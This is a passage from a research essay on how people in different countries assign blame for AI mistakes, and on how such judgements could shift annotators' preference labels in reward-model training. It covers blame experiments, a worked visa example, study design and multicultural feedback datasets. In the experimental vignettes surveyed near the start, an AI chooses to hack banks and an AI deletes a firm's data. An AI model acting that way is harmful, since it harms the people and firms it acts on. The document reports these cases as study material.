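Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. In the misuse version, the developer had learned from safety tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants thought the developer was best able to foresee the outcome, and gave the developer 78 points for blame. In the version where the AI chose hacking, the developer had not run the tests. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially in that second version, but hardly changed the AI's. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming the developer did not require them to blame the user less.

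Describing the AI in more detail had a similar effect. In the version where the AI chose the method, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28 when the story split the system into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. A study that compares countries therefore needs to name the same parties in every translation. If only the Korean translation mentioned the developer, for example, Korean participants could appear more lenient towards users.

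People's reasons for blaming other people also may not apply to machines. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), 209 Americans read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant, and another 406 read about one that gave a hospital patient low priority. When the stated reason for the decision was the person's gender, participants blamed the system's developer and the organisation using it more, but blamed the system only slightly more or no more. When the patient died, participants blamed all three more, and their blame of the hospital rose most.

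Across their three experiments, how much participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Participants who thought it did blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed the other parties. The refusals in the mine study therefore matter when comparing countries. Two countries could have the same average blame for a model even if everyone in one country blames it moderately, while half the people in the other blame it heavily and half refuse to blame it.

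Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested what happens to this blame when people can no longer assign it to the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a firm's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. All of them then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

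Three jurors started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript and handled this differently:

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror transferred the AI's share of the blame to the company, the second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, and the third reduced the company's share. In 73% of the judgements that had faulted the AI, the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. In 27%, at least one of them received more than a proportional split would have given.

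*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in which it was unclear which member of a team had made a mistake. Participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, because they saw the AI as less autonomous. This fits the results of Carro and Lagnado, whose participants blamed the AI heavily only when it had clearly made its own choice.

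*Human and machine drivers* reports a survey of 1,657 people in China and South Korea about crashes of automated vehicles. In both countries, people held the human less responsible the more the vehicle drove itself, partly because the human seemed to have less control. This was true both when participants rated responsibility and when they divided it up. The survey had no Western sample, so it cannot show whether East Asians divide blame differently from Americans.

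### Does a mind attract blame?

One reason to expect national differences is that people may differ in how readily they see a mind in a machine. Psychologists usually distinguish between two aspects of mind, agency (the capacity to plan and control oneself) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain or joy).

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people who see more mind in an AI also blame it more. Joo recruited participants online through Prolific and did not compare countries. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as an AI labelling photos of Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share was about 4 percentage points higher and the company's was about 3 points lower.

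This might only mean that people who tend to blame AI also tend to describe it as having a mind. In the second study, Joo therefore gave the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film in some versions of the story. These details made participants see the AI as having more of a mind and blame it more. This time they rated each party separately, and they did not blame the company less. Blame for the human parties rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

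In the third study, 101 people again had to divide 100%, and the company's share again fell when the AI had a personality. But the evidence for this is weak, because the effects on both the AI and the company were significant only when Joo tested for changes in one direction. Also, when shares must add up to 100%, an increase in one party's share has to reduce another's. Giving an assistant a personality may therefore not protect its developer from blame, unless people have to divide a fixed amount, as they might in a court or a questionnaire.

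The jurors' views of AI in everyday life were only weakly related to how much they blamed it. The AI's share of fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and neither correlation was significant. Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems participants used themselves, whereas Joo asked about the AI in the story. Someone could think that ChatGPT has no feelings and still see the AI in a story about deleted files as a careless agent.

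Perceived mind can explain a difference in blame between countries only if it varies between them and also predicts blame. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) give evidence on the first condition in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. Participants then rated how humanlike it was, from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

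The countries fell into two groups, with average ratings of 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The difference is fairly large, over half a standard deviation, but the groups do not separate East from West. Countries culturally further from the United States tended to have higher ratings (*r* = 0.52), but with only ten countries this could easily be chance.

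Three quarters of the participants also rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness. They wrote much more often about how the conversation flowed or how fast the chatbot replied. A high rating for consciousness on a questionnaire may therefore mean only that the chat went well.

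These results seem to conflict with the mine study, in which Japanese students attributed more mind to robots than Americans did. On ten-point scales, the students averaged 7.3 for agency and 3.5 for experience, compared with 6.0 and 2.2 among the Americans. The conflict may be due to the method, since the students answered general questions about robots while the ten-country participants had just talked to a chatbot. Japan and the United States could also belong to the same group of countries and still differ.

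Neither study shows that perceived mind explains national differences in blame. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not measure blame. Komatsu and colleagues did, but their ratings of perceived mind did not predict the differences between Japan and the United States in how often people refused to judge the robot or in what they thought it was permitted to do. Seeing the AI as humanlike could explain why participants in India held it responsible, but not why they also gave its programmer and producer higher ratings than OECD participants did.

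### Why the simple forecast fails

Only the milder Japanese ratings support the forecast, and those ratings were also milder for a human repairman. The Korean and Indian results contradict it. One reason may be that an AI model's circumstances result largely from other people's decisions, so someone who cites those circumstances may blame those people as well as the model, just as Japanese students blamed the school and its principals as well as the cook.

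The forecast also leaves out what people expect of machines. A person who thinks software should never get a visa rule wrong may judge the assistant harshly even if they can list many circumstances that contributed to the mistake.

Where East Asians do blame a machine less, the reason may instead be that they tend to blame themselves. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment with only Japanese participants. The researchers note that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, and suggest that people elsewhere might blame the robot more. That would fit the weaker self-serving bias in Asian samples, and it would make Japanese annotators more forgiving only of answers to their own prompts.

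Testing the forecast properly would require asking people in several countries both what caused a model's mistake and how much they blame each party for it. Zhang and Kyong Lee came closest. They measured how Koreans and Americans explained a robot's failures, but related those explanations to trust in the robot rather than blame.

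## How a judgement of fault changes a preference label, and how to measure it

Blaming a machine affects its training only if the blame changes which response an annotator prefers. Some annotation tasks consist entirely of finding fault, but others give the annotator no reason to think about it, so blame can hardly affect the preference.

### Tasks that invite a judgement of fault

| Task | Question in the visa case | Does the annotator have to judge fault? |
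|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Is the answer written correctly? | No |
| Checkable facts | Does the traveller need a visa today? | No, if the annotator can look it up |
| Severity of harm | How bad is it to give this traveller the old rule? | Partly, because the harm depends on whether the traveller ought to check |
| Honesty | Did the assistant mislead the traveller? | Yes, because misleading someone on purpose requires knowing the truth |
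| Locating an error | Which part of the system went wrong? | Yes |
| Predicting behaviour | Will the assistant repeat the next old document? | Partly, because the answer depends on what caused the mistake |

Published guidelines include criteria that annotators can apply without deciding who is at fault. *EvalAgent* (2025), a paper on criteria for judging responses, gives correct grammar in its annotator instructions as an example of a criterion too obvious to need stating. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe over 40,000 comparisons of responses collected for the chip company NVIDIA. They encouraged annotators to check claims by searching the web, and told them to penalise responses in the wrong language.

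In *ExCAM* (2026), a project on detecting cultural errors in text, reference data often made it simple for annotators to tell whether an error was present, but the researchers treated the error's severity as subjective.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI first asked annotators whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the response. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content. OpenAI also measured whether the model's statements were true rather than whether the model was honest, since honesty depends on what the model believes.

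Annotators judge fault most openly when several AI agents work on a task together and the developer wants to know which one caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts examine 184 failures. The paper formally defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were given a looser guideline, which told them to pick the one agent directly responsible "in your mind" and allowed some subjectivity. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

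Experts disagree even more when they have less guidance. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 records of failed tasks and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of the right approach. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

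Annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) named one responsible agent per failure and agreed fairly well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. None of these projects compared countries, but they show how far people with similar expertise can differ about fault.

A guideline can also settle the question with a rule. *CoLFA* (2026) describes one for cases where one agent hands work to another. If the instruction already contains the decisive error, the annotator marks the instruction. The annotator marks the recipient only if it departs from the instruction or adds a decisive error of its own. Under this rule, the pasted paragraph would be at fault for the missed flight, and the assistant would not. *VerifyMAS* (2026) has a similar rule for a model that looks for faults. The model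 excuses agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed. Annotators could still disagree about whether failing to question an old date counts as an action.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) took another approach by requiring raters to judge only the visible text and not guess which system had produced it. It also warned them that some responses might begin in the middle of a sentence because of how the text was produced, which in effect made a situational attribution for them.

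Whether annotators judge fault when comparing the same two responses can depend on the guideline. If they may look up the visa rule and must put truth first, the response with the current rule wins, whoever is to blame for the use of the old one. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator who thinks helping means working from the user's document could choose a different response under each instruction.

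### From a share of fault to a vote

Suppose the travel assistant has a standing instruction to answer from the user's own documents. Response A follows the pasted paragraph and says the traveller needs no visa. Response B, which earlier only added a warning, now contradicts the paragraph and says the traveller needs one. The annotators cannot look up the visa rule.

Let *a* be the share of fault, from 0 to 1, that an annotator would place on the model if the paragraph turned out to be wrong and the model had repeated it. An annotator with a high *a* thinks the model should know better than to trust old text, and tends to choose B. An annotator with a low *a* thinks that A did its job and that B overstepped. An invented equation for the link is

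log-odds of preferring B = −1.48 + 3.58*a*.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing B divided by the chance of choosing A. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal B's score minus A's, so the equation also gives the score difference that a reward model would learn from such annotators alone.

| Share of fault on the model | Log-odds of B | Annotators who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
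| 0 | −1.48 | 19% |
| 0.30 | −0.41 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 58% |
| 0.55 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.80 | 1.38 | 80% |
| 1 | 2.10 | 89% |

If annotators in one country place 0.8 of the fault on the model, they prefer B 80% of the time. If annotators in another country place 0.3 of the fault on it, they prefer B 40% of the time. Reward models trained separately on each country's labels would then rank the responses in opposite orders. If the shares are instead 0.55 and 0.50, the two groups prefer B 62% and 58% of the time, and both reward models would favour B.

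The real gap could be somewhere in between. Japanese students and Americans in the mine study differed by about 10 points out of 100 in how much they blamed the repairman or robot. If that corresponded to a gap of 0.1 in *a*, the vote would move by about 8 points near the middle of the table, although a blame rating on a slider is not the same as a share of fault.

A country's average share of fault placed on the model can mislead, because the percentage of annotators who prefer B does not change linearly with that share. If every annotator places half the fault on the model, 58% prefer B. If half of them place all the fault on the model and the other half refuse to blame a machine, the average share is still 0.5, but only 54% prefer B.

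No study has yet estimated this slope. It could be much smaller than 3.58, or close to zero if annotators judge fault but ignore it when they choose. Individual choices are hard to predict even from qualities that people clearly reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports how strongly ratings in the first turn of a conversation were associated with features of the responses, such as length. Used as weights, these associations predicted which of two later responses a participant preferred in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But both responses in each pair came from the same model, so they may have differed less than A and B do.

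Labels alone don't show the share of fault. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) gives an example of two annotators who chose the same category but whose explanations described different problems. Researchers might therefore get an easy first look at the slope by sorting written reasons by whom the annotator faults.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort annotators' reasons by the qualities they mentioned. Qualities close to the project's own criteria, which included helpfulness and correctness, appeared in 90.1% of the reasons, and style in only 5.9%. The paper attributes this to its guidance to focus on substance. But annotators who know they should judge substance may write about it even when something else, such as a judgement of fault, influenced their choice.

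### Other reasons for labels to differ

Annotators in two countries could place the same share of fault on the model and still prefer B at different rates. In the Texas study by Park and colleagues, perceived causes affected blame about 60% as strongly among East Asian Americans as among European Americans. If the slope in the visa equation shrank in the same proportion, to about 2.17, annotators who placed 0.8 of the fault on the model would prefer B 56% of the time instead of 80%.

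The constant, −1.48, covers everything else that makes people favour A or B. Several rival explanations for a difference between countries belong there.

Politeness could affect a preference label separately from fault, because an annotator could hold the model entirely at fault and still dislike B's manner. Gârbacea argues that politeness conventions and ideas of acceptable content vary dramatically between cultures, but bases this on other people's work rather than new measurements. Telling a customer that their document is wrong may seem helpful in one place and rude in another. Ideas of harm could also affect the label, because some annotators may worry more about a missed flight and others about an unnecessary visa fee.

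B will probably also be longer than A, because it has to explain why the paragraph is wrong. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with a rating 2.1 points lower. If annotators in two countries differ in how much they like long answers or disclaimers, their votes on the visa pair will differ even if they agree about fault.

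Language is hard to separate from country because most annotators work in the language of the place where they live. A translated question can shift the answers by itself, and some of the apparent effect may also be noise. *Lost in Translation* (2026) estimates this noise for bias scores of language models by measuring how much the scores change when the language stays the same. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier study across languages had reported this figure. A comparison of Korean and English labels needs the same baseline, which a researcher could get by having some annotators repeat the task in the same language a few weeks later.

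Familiarity with AI and attitudes to it also affect labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels suggested by an AI system, and those with more negative views of AI changed the labels more often. They sometimes changed correct labels, but they also missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. This finding covers fewer than half of the annotators, because the rest skipped the survey about attitudes. If people in one country are warier of AI, they may choose the response that looks less gullible even if they assign responsibility in the same way as people elsewhere.

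Pay and recruitment can produce differences that look cultural. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used annotators from 77 countries and regions. One company managed those who judged general, scientific and coding tasks, and another managed those who judged tasks in languages other than English. On a scale from −3 to 3, the first company's annotators mostly gave firm preferences, with peaks near −2 and 2, while the second company's ratings clustered around 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual tasks were easier and the responses therefore closer in quality. Someone who saw only the languages might conclude that English speakers hold stronger opinions.

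Even the definition of a national sample varies. Annotators for *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) qualified if they had spent at least five of the previous 15 years in the country concerned. Five years is probably enough to know which units of measurement people use, as the task required, but it is less clear that it is enough for a study of how people learn to explain behaviour. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest asking participants how long they have lived in their home country and at what age they arrived.

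### What a forced choice removes

Response style is a habit of using a scale the same way whatever the question. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) mentions two common forms: agreeing with any statement regardless of its wording, and choosing the ends of a scale. According to a study cited in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, response bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in answers to psychological questionnaires. That share is small, but it could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 62% and 58%.

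A forced choice between A and B removes some of this. There is no statement to agree with, and an annotator who would have answered "much better" gives the same label as one who would have answered "slightly better".

Other habits can still affect the label. An annotator who sees no real difference between the responses still has to choose, and may pick the one on the left or the longer one. Suppose that 80% of annotators with an opinion prefer B in both countries. In one country 10% of annotators have no opinion and choose at random, and in the other 30% do. B will then get 77% of the votes in the first country and 71% in the second. This gap is larger than the one between 62% and 58%, even though annotators with an opinion prefer B at the same rate in both countries. Putting B on the left half of the time prevents a habit of choosing the left from favouring either response, but random choices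 still pull the vote towards 50%.

Allowing ties helps if people use them only when they are indifferent. But some annotators may call two responses equal out of modesty, even though they lean towards one. If the developer discards ties, as many do, these preferences are lost from the training data.

Cleaning the data can also change a difference between countries. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best for each pair of responses, and excluded the pair if these scores were more than two points apart. They then averaged and rounded the scores, and did not train on pairs with a result of 0. Their scale has no midpoint, so three scores that don't all favour the same response are either more than two points apart or a mix of −1 and 1, whose average rounds to 0. The reward model therefore learns only from pairs on which all three scores favour the same response.

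Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree would exaggerate the gap for the visa pair. If each country had three independent annotators per pair and 62% of individuals in one country preferred B, all three would choose B 24% of the time (0.62³) and A 5% of the time (0.38³). B would therefore win about 81% of the remaining pairs. In the other country, where 58% prefer B, it would win about 72%. The 4-point gap in individual preferences would become 9 points in the training data, so a study of fault should keep every label.

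### A study that could tell the causes apart

Everyone in the study would judge the same pairs of responses, matched for length. In half of the pairs, the choice would depend on who is at fault, as in the visa pair. In the other half, it would depend on grammar or a fact that annotators can look up. If two countries differ as much on grammar as on the visa pair, the cause is probably recruitment or response style.

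The annotator would see the system prompt for some pairs but not for others. This matters because Koreans and Americans have differed most when the circumstances were prominent. The comparison can also be used to estimate the slope. Suppose that showing the prompt lowers the average share of fault from 0.55 to 0.35 and the preference for B from 62% to 44%. The log-odds fall by about 0.73 and the share by 0.20, which gives a slope of about 3.7. Comparing annotators who blame the model with those who do not would be weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

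The calculation works only if the prompt affects labels solely by changing who seems at fault. An instruction to answer from the user's documents probably doesn't meet this condition, because someone who reads it may prefer A simply for following it. A better experiment would keep the instruction the same and vary a note saying whether the assistant could have consulted an official visa database. The note changes what the assistant could have done about the error but not which response follows the instruction.

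Annotators would also answer separate questions about cause (what produced the wrong answer), blame (how much each party deserves) and prediction (what the same model would do with another old document). The questions would name the user, the model and the developer in every language. In a simple precedent, *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university annotators compared two answers and chose which looked more human and which they would rather endorse. They saw both questions on one page, with an instruction to treat them as separate judgements.

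Such an instruction is unlikely to be enough for fault, because annotators may make their second answer fit their first. A random half of the annotators should therefore choose a response before they see any question about fault, and the other half should answer those questions first. If the order changes the votes, those from the group that chose a response first are probably closer to ordinary annotation, where nobody asks about fault.

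Researchers could separate the effect of language from that of country by randomly assigning bilingual annotators in Korea to work in Korean or English. Because these annotators may not be typical Koreans, researchers could also compare annotators in the United States, India and Singapore who all work in English. This would compare countries without the need for translation.

The study should leave out cultural reminders, such as the priming step that *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* used to bring the target country to annotators' minds. The six failed experiments in Hong Kong give little reason to expect such a step to change how people explain behaviour, but if it did, it could create the difference that the study sets out to measure. The study should also leave out decorations meant to bring a culture to mind. Wang and colleagues, who studied the cartoon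 fish, mention an experiment that used three bamboo ornaments or seven Christmas cards on the wall for this purpose.

| Comparison | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Visa pairs and grammar pairs | Judgements of fault from recruitment and response style |
| System prompt shown and hidden | Attention to circumstances from a general liking for A or B |
| Database available and unavailable | The effect of fault from the wish to see instructions obeyed |
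| Korean and English, assigned at random | Language from country |
| The same task twice in one language | Real differences from noise |

Familiarity with AI is harder to control for, because researchers cannot assign it at random. They could ask annotators about it and compare those with similar experience. They could also recruit through the same company in each country and match pay to local wages, although this would not make the people who sign up equally typical of their countries.

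### Whether the questions mean the same thing

Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Psychologists usually test it with several questions about one underlying quantity, here the amount of fault that someone really places on the model. They assume that

answer = intercept + loading × fault + noise.

The loading is how much an answer rises when the underlying judgement rises by one point. If the Korean translation of "blame" is closer to "was involved in", the answers may hardly depend on fault, which would make the loading lower than in English. The intercept is the expected answer when the underlying judgement is zero. If the Korean word instead sounds harsher than "blame", Koreans may give ratings one point lower for the same underlying judgement, which would lower the intercept by one point.

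*Position* (2025), which argues against using human psychological tests on AI, notes that weaker forms of invariance exist, such as metric invariance, which requires only equal loadings. Comparing how strongly fault affects labels in two countries requires equal loadings, while comparing how much fault people place on the model also requires equal intercepts. A study could therefore fail the test for equal intercepts and still estimate how strongly fault affects labels.

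Researchers disagree about how strict invariance tests should be. *GYROval* describes a dispute over an index of "emancipative values", which researchers use to compare countries. One analysis found that only the part about personal choices such as abortion was equivalent across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the demand for strict invariance. For questions about fault, it would be sensible to run the tests and drop the questions that behave very differently across groups. This requires several questions about each party, because with a single blame slider, researchers can't tell whether people judge the case differently or use the word "blame" differently.

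### Fixed cases as anchors

King and colleagues developed another remedy, anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fixed cases. Everyone rates these cases on the same scale as the question of interest, and the ratings show how each person uses the scale.

King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated how much say invented people had, such as Moses, who lacks clean water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. When King and colleagues measured each person's answer against that person's ratings of the invented people, Mexico ranked higher than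 China.

Two annotators might rate the model's fault in four cases as follows, from 0 to 100:

| Case | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the assistant to copy out an old rule, and it does | 30 | 10 |
| The user pastes an undated rule, and the assistant repeats it | 60 | 30 |
| The user pastes nothing, and the assistant invents a rule | 90 | 60 |
| The visa answer | 50 | 40 |

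Annotator 1 gives the visa answer a higher raw fault rating than Annotator 2 does. But Annotator 1 places it below the undated rule, while Annotator 2 places it above. With three fixed cases, the method of King and colleagues gives a score from 1 (below all of them) to 7 (above all of them). Annotator 1 scores 3 and Annotator 2 scores 5, so by this measure Annotator 2 faults the answer more.

The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the fixed cases as for the case of interest, and that everyone sees the same amount of the quantity in each fixed case, apart from random error. The second assumption is a serious problem for fault, because how much fault a model bears for copying out an old rule is itself an attribution, whereas whether Moses can vote is a fact in the story. If people in one country really place less fault on models in every case, the method will treat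 their opinion as a habit of giving low ratings and remove it.

Fixed cases are safer for predictions, because they can include facts. For example, a case could describe an assistant that repeated old rules in 90 of 100 tests, and annotators could rate how likely it is to do so again. For fault, the researchers would need cases so clear that people in every country explain them the same way. They could check this by asking annotators to explain the cases in their own words. Such anchors would mainly fix the two ends of the scale.

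They also work only if people can tell them apart. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used answers known to be right or wrong as anchors for AI judges. On a five-point scale, the judges rated the right answers 1.59 points higher than the wrong ones without seeing the correct answer, and 3.30 points higher when they were shown it. Human annotators may have similar trouble, so each fixed case about visas should state the current rule.

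*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) notes that researchers had not formally tested many of the vignettes in use against the two assumptions. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* describes some of the methods for doing so. *Reducing Cross-Cultural Comparability Bias Obtained with Measurement Invariance Analysis*, by Menold, Biddle and colleagues, combines vignettes with invariance tests in samples of refugees.

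### How many annotators it would take

The standard formula for the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that prefer B. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. For 80% against 40%, the answer is about 20 judgements per group. For 62% against 58%, it is about 2,350.

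Labels from one person are not independent, because someone who trusts documents in one case tends to trust them in the next. If labels by the same annotator correlate at 0.1 and each annotator gives 20, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many labels as it would if they were independent. It therefore needs about 6,800 labels per group, from about 340 annotators. Asking each person for more labels has limited benefit. With 100 labels each, the study would still need about 256 annotators per group, and it would need at least 235 however many labels each person gave.

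These numbers are only for detecting a gap between two countries. Detecting whether the system prompt *changes* the gap is harder. Suppose the gap is 4 points with the prompt shown and zero with it hidden. If different people see the two versions, the study needs about 1,360 annotators in each country, again with 20 labels each. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues criticise Many Labs 2 for overlooking a similar problem, since it discussed statistical power for the main effects but not for the differences between samples.

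If each annotator judges ten pairs with the prompt and ten without, about 420 annotators per country would be enough, because each person's general leaning towards A or B cancels out. This assumes that people within a country react to the prompt about equally; if they don't, more annotators would be needed. Annotators who have seen some prompts may start to imagine one when it is hidden. Showing all the hidden-prompt pairs first would avoid this, but it would mix the effect of the prompt with those of practice and fatigue. That matters less for comparing countries, as long as annotators in both tire at about the same rate.

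The 20 labels also have to come from 20 different pairs of responses. If all the pairs concerned visas, even labels from thousands of annotators could not show whether the difference extends to medical advice or computer code.

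## What feedback collected in several countries shows

To detect a four-point gap between two countries in how annotators judge fault, a study would need about 340 annotators in each country. Several public datasets include that many. Their annotators judged whether responses were good, safe or offensive, but nobody asked them what had caused a response, who was to blame for it, or what the model would do next.

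### Three early datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial topic. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good.

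The models' rankings depended on where participants came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. But the rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. Topics also differed by region. Participants from the United States, for example, asked about abortion more often than those from anywhere else. The Llama model may have done badly in Asia because of the topics discussed there.

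The researchers had instructed the models to limit their answers to 50 words. Participants apparently saw only the conversation, so anyone annoyed by a curt answer had good reason to blame the model.

At the end of each conversation, participants rated possible reasons for their choice, such as that the answer was well written. They also wrote a comment, averaging 29 words, about what was good, bad or missing. These questions concern why the participant chose an answer, not why the model gave it. The ratings were only weakly related to what the same people had called important in an earlier survey. A general questionnaire about who is responsible for AI mistakes might therefore also poorly predict what annotators fault in a particular answer.

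In the larger part of *DICES Dataset* (2023), people in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 conversations in which the user had tried to provoke a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses these data, words the question as whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, bias and misinformation. This wording leaves little room to excuse the chatbot, because a reply can be unsafe even if the user provoked it.

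The smaller part has 350 conversations and 123 raters, 19 of whom the researchers excluded over doubts about quality. Safety experts also rated these conversations and gave reasons. Those reasons could contain attributions, but they cannot show whether ordinary American and Indian raters explain a reply differently.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale. People had written the comments, so raters had no model to blame or system prompt to read.

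Half of the participants first read a definition of extremely offensive language that mentioned hurtful words used "in order to insult" someone, while the other half used their own definition. The supplied definition brings the task close to attribution because it makes the writer's intention relevant. People in different societies give intention different weight, so it would be worth checking whether the definition changed ratings more in some countries than in others.

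Participants agreed little with one another, even within the same region. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement within each of eight world regions was between 0.09 and 0.14, while agreement with people from other regions was between 0.09 and 0.11. The researchers had picked many of the comments because they were likely to divide people. Agreement was higher than in any region, at 0.18, in one group of people from several regions who had similar moral values.

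People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. This is odd, because the comments were in English and many people in North America and Oceania are native speakers. Perhaps people elsewhere were less willing to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings were guesses.

### How much culture adds to rater and item differences

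In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and who they are. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified. The eight are PRISM, the larger part of DICES, D3CODE, two datasets on AI-generated images (DIVE and CulturalFrames), and three on hateful or otherwise harmful text (NLPositionality, CREHate and Severity). None of the eight tasks was about cause or blame.

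They analysed each dataset with a multilevel model, a statistical model that separates several sources of variation. In its simplest form, for ratings on a scale, it assumes that

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + noise.

Ratings are higher when the rater is strict or the comment is vicious. Saakyan and colleagues then added to the model either each rater's demographics (age, gender and, where known, ethnicity), the "cultural zone" of the rater's country, or both. If the zone explains why some raters are stricter than others, adding it should reduce the unexplained variance in strictness.

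The zones come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Countries in the same zone can be far apart. For example, Guatemala and the Philippines are both in "Latin America".

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Reduction from zone alone | Reduction from zone after demographics |
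|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | 2.6% | −0.3% (n.s.) |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Conversations with chatbots | about 1,300 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot replies | 119 | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 1.7% (n.s.) | 2.1% (n.s.) |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | about 4,300 | 5.2% | 4.8% |
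| CREHate | Toxicity of text | about 1,000 | 0.4% (n.s.) | 1.1% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | about 1,400 | 3.3% | 3.2% |

A negative reduction means that the unexplained variance rose slightly.

Even after allowing for demographics, zones improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. They reduced prediction error by 4.6% on average, but much of that came from CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. This makes it hard to tell whether low ratings reflect strict raters or bad images. The median reduction, which a single extreme value hardly affects, was 2.7%.

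These percentages refer only to differences in strictness between raters. If such differences made up a fifth of all variation in ratings, to take an invented figure, reducing them by 5% would reduce the total variation by 1%.

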